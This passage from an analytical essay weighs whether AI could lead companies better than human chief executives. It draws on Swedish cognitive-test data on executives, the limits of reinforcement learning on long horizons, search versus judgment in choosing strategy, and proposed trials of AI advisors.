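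Barak and Edelman's argument relies on people being able to follow the advisor's reasoning. They point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, which is why undergraduates can learn the quantum mechanics that took generations to discover. But by their own definition, nobody can check a strategy in advance. Leaders may then reject good advice because they can't verify it, an obstacle that an AI chief executive would not face. A board might still refuse to appoint one, as Barak and Edelman expect, since even human chief executives are hard to evaluate.

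A footnote in Barak and Edelman's essay also weakens the case for the human-led firm. In the 1990s and 2000s, chess teams of a person and a computer consistently beat computers playing alone, but they presume that such tournaments died out because the human player became superfluous. In the Kickstarter test, combining people's forecasts with the AI's likewise did no better than the best model alone.

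### What has changed since 2022

Some of Barak and Edelman's premises about AI are now out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train models that reason through problems before answering. Evans gives the examples of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, which learned to debate with themselves without being programmed to, and do so more on harder problems.

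Barak and Edelman also saw no evidence in deep learning that an AI could have superhuman business intuition it couldn't explain. The Kickstarter result is some evidence of such intuition, at least over short periods. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion, but AI has since outperformed professional canvassers.

Their most technical premise has held up better. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a long sequence of actions, and any action might lead to a dead end, it will rarely get a signal to learn from. With a 10 percent chance of a dead end at each step, a ten-step plan succeeds 35 percent of the time, but a 100-step plan succeeds about three times in 100,000. Reasoning models get around this on problems with answers that a computer can check, because they can start again from the same point many times, but a company can't enter the same market a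 thousand times. Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University argues in the debate that this kind of training also needs reliable examples of right answers, and that it isn't clear what these would be for major strategic decisions.

A model may not need training on strategy to become good at it, though. General-purpose language models beat managers at picking Kickstarter projects, so some skill evidently carries over from other training material. It is still unclear how much of it carries over to decisions that take years to judge.

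### How clever chief executives are

Barak and Edelman support their claim about long horizons with test scores. Swedish men used to take a cognitive test when they entered military service, and a study by Dal Bó and colleagues linked the scores to later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the male average | Average yearly earnings, in Swedish kronor |
|---|---|---|
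| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Company leaders, who make the longest-range decisions, earn more than doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if leading a company depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

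That test is too strict. Suppose boards ranked all men by whatever they look for in a chief executive and took the best one in a thousand. Those men would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the boards' ranking. They would average nearly as much on the cognitive test only if boards looked for almost nothing but cognitive ability. An average test score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean implies a correlation of 0.85 / 3.4 = 0.25 between test scores and the boards' ranking. Test scores would then have a modest influence, accounting for about 6 percent of the ranking's variance.

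Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same kind of military data to study 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom had run companies. Chief executives' cognitive ability rose steadily with company size, as Gabaix and Landier's model predicts. Those running companies with more than $1.3 billion in assets scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than those running companies with less than $13 million.

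The median chief executive of a large company was cleverer than only 83 percent of men. He beat 92 percent on an interview-based score for qualities such as emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait raised a man's chance of becoming a chief executive, and gave these qualities a weight of 58 percent, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. Even among men who beat the median chief executive on the combined measure, more than 100 times as many worked in lower management as ran large companies.

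Some critics of Barak and Edelman argue that companies would not pay chief executives so much if ability did not matter. High pay is weak evidence that cognitive ability in particular matters. Chief executives of large Swedish companies earned about 12 times as much as the rest of the population, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues accounted for all three traits. About nine-tenths of the pay premium, measured on a logarithmic scale, reflects something else, such as experience, connections, luck or bargaining power.

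Barak and Edelman draw the opposite conclusion from pay. They argue that if smarter chief executives would make companies better off, companies that already pay so much would have hired them. They assume that boards correct expensive mistakes quickly, but football coaches, who were also well paid and often dismissed, kept kicking too often on fourth down for decades.

Adams and colleagues also found that the three traits explained very little of how companies' policies and performance differed under different chief executives. This supports Barak and Edelman less than it seems to, because the differences were estimated from executives who moved between companies, as in Bertrand and Schoar. Placebo tests have since suggested that most of the differences estimated this way are noise, which no trait could explain. Overall, the Swedish evidence suggests that cognitive ability matters somewhat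 within the human range, but we can infer little from it about a system far outside that range.

### Winning without better foresight

One reader replied to Barak and Edelman that an AI needs to find only one superior strategy, so they would have to show that no such strategy exists anywhere. That is a fair objection to a claim that AI could never outmaneuver people, but it gives less support to forecasts about organizations in general, since one brilliant strategy transforms one company. Bonelli's findings on investors also suggest that AI tools may be worst at recognizing the rare exceptional case.

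Csaszar has a more practical answer. Chess programs play very well with only a rough ability to judge a position, because they examine so many. An AI could likewise generate and score millions of combinations of products, customers and business models. Suppose the true values of possible strategies follow a bell curve, and an AI's scores correlate with those values at 0.3. A human team's scores correlate at 0.6, but the team has time to consider only ten strategies.

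| Who chooses | Strategies considered | Average value of the top-scoring strategy, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | 10 | 0.92 |
| AI | 10 | 0.46 |
| AI | 1,000 | 0.97 |
| AI | 1,000,000 | 1.46 |

Searching more options can make up for poor judgment, though with sharply diminishing returns. It doesn't help if the scores are unrelated to the strategies' true values, because the highest-scoring of a million strategies is then likely to be no better than average. Chess programs also know the rules, so they can work out exactly which positions a move allows. But an AI that simulates rivals and customers has to guess how they will respond, and a search through a million options will tend to pick those for which its guesses are too optimistic.

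An AI-run firm could also win by deciding faster. In Barak and Edelman's contest both firms have AI engineers, so neither has an advantage in carrying out a decision, but the human-led firm still has to wait for people to decide. If both can build and test a product in a week, but the human-led firm needs six more weeks for meetings and approvals, it can make about seven attempts a year while the AI-run firm makes 52. The AI-run firm could then win by learning from its failures, even if its foresight were no better. This works only for choices that a firm can try and reverse at low cost, which by definition excludes strategic decisions. An AI-run firm might therefore gain most by finding ways to turn large commitments into small experiments.

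The arguments so far concern firms that hand over much of their work and many of their decisions to AI. They give little support to the forecast that AI advice to a company's leaders will transform the company. Pidun and colleagues expect AI advisors to cause a "traffic jam of good ideas", because an organization can absorb only so much change at once. On present evidence, the forecasts about advisors are overstated for most organizations over the next few years. Forecasts about companies that AI largely runs are unproven, but the Swedish scores and the limits of long-range prediction are not strong enough evidence to rule them out.

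A fairly small trial could test the forecast that AI advisors will transform companies. If it gave an advisor to about 300 randomly chosen companies, compared them with similar companies without one, and measured productivity as precisely as the Belgian study did, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a productivity gain of 3.6 percent. It would probably miss the gain of about 0.4 percent implied by the middle scenario. But it would very likely detect a gain of about 4.6 percent, which is what a company with yearly sales about equal to its assets would need to double an average return on assets. Finding no gain after several years would therefore be strong evidence against transformation, while a gain of about 4.6 percent would show that the scenarios here are too cautious.

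Testing the forecast about AI-run companies requires the contest that Barak and Edelman imagined, between two companies with the same AI staff, one led by a human chief executive and the other by an AI. Researchers could start by simulating several years of business, with rivals that respond to each company's decisions. If the AI-led companies' lead over the human-led ones kept growing as the simulations covered longer periods, that would cast serious doubt on the claim of diminishing returns.
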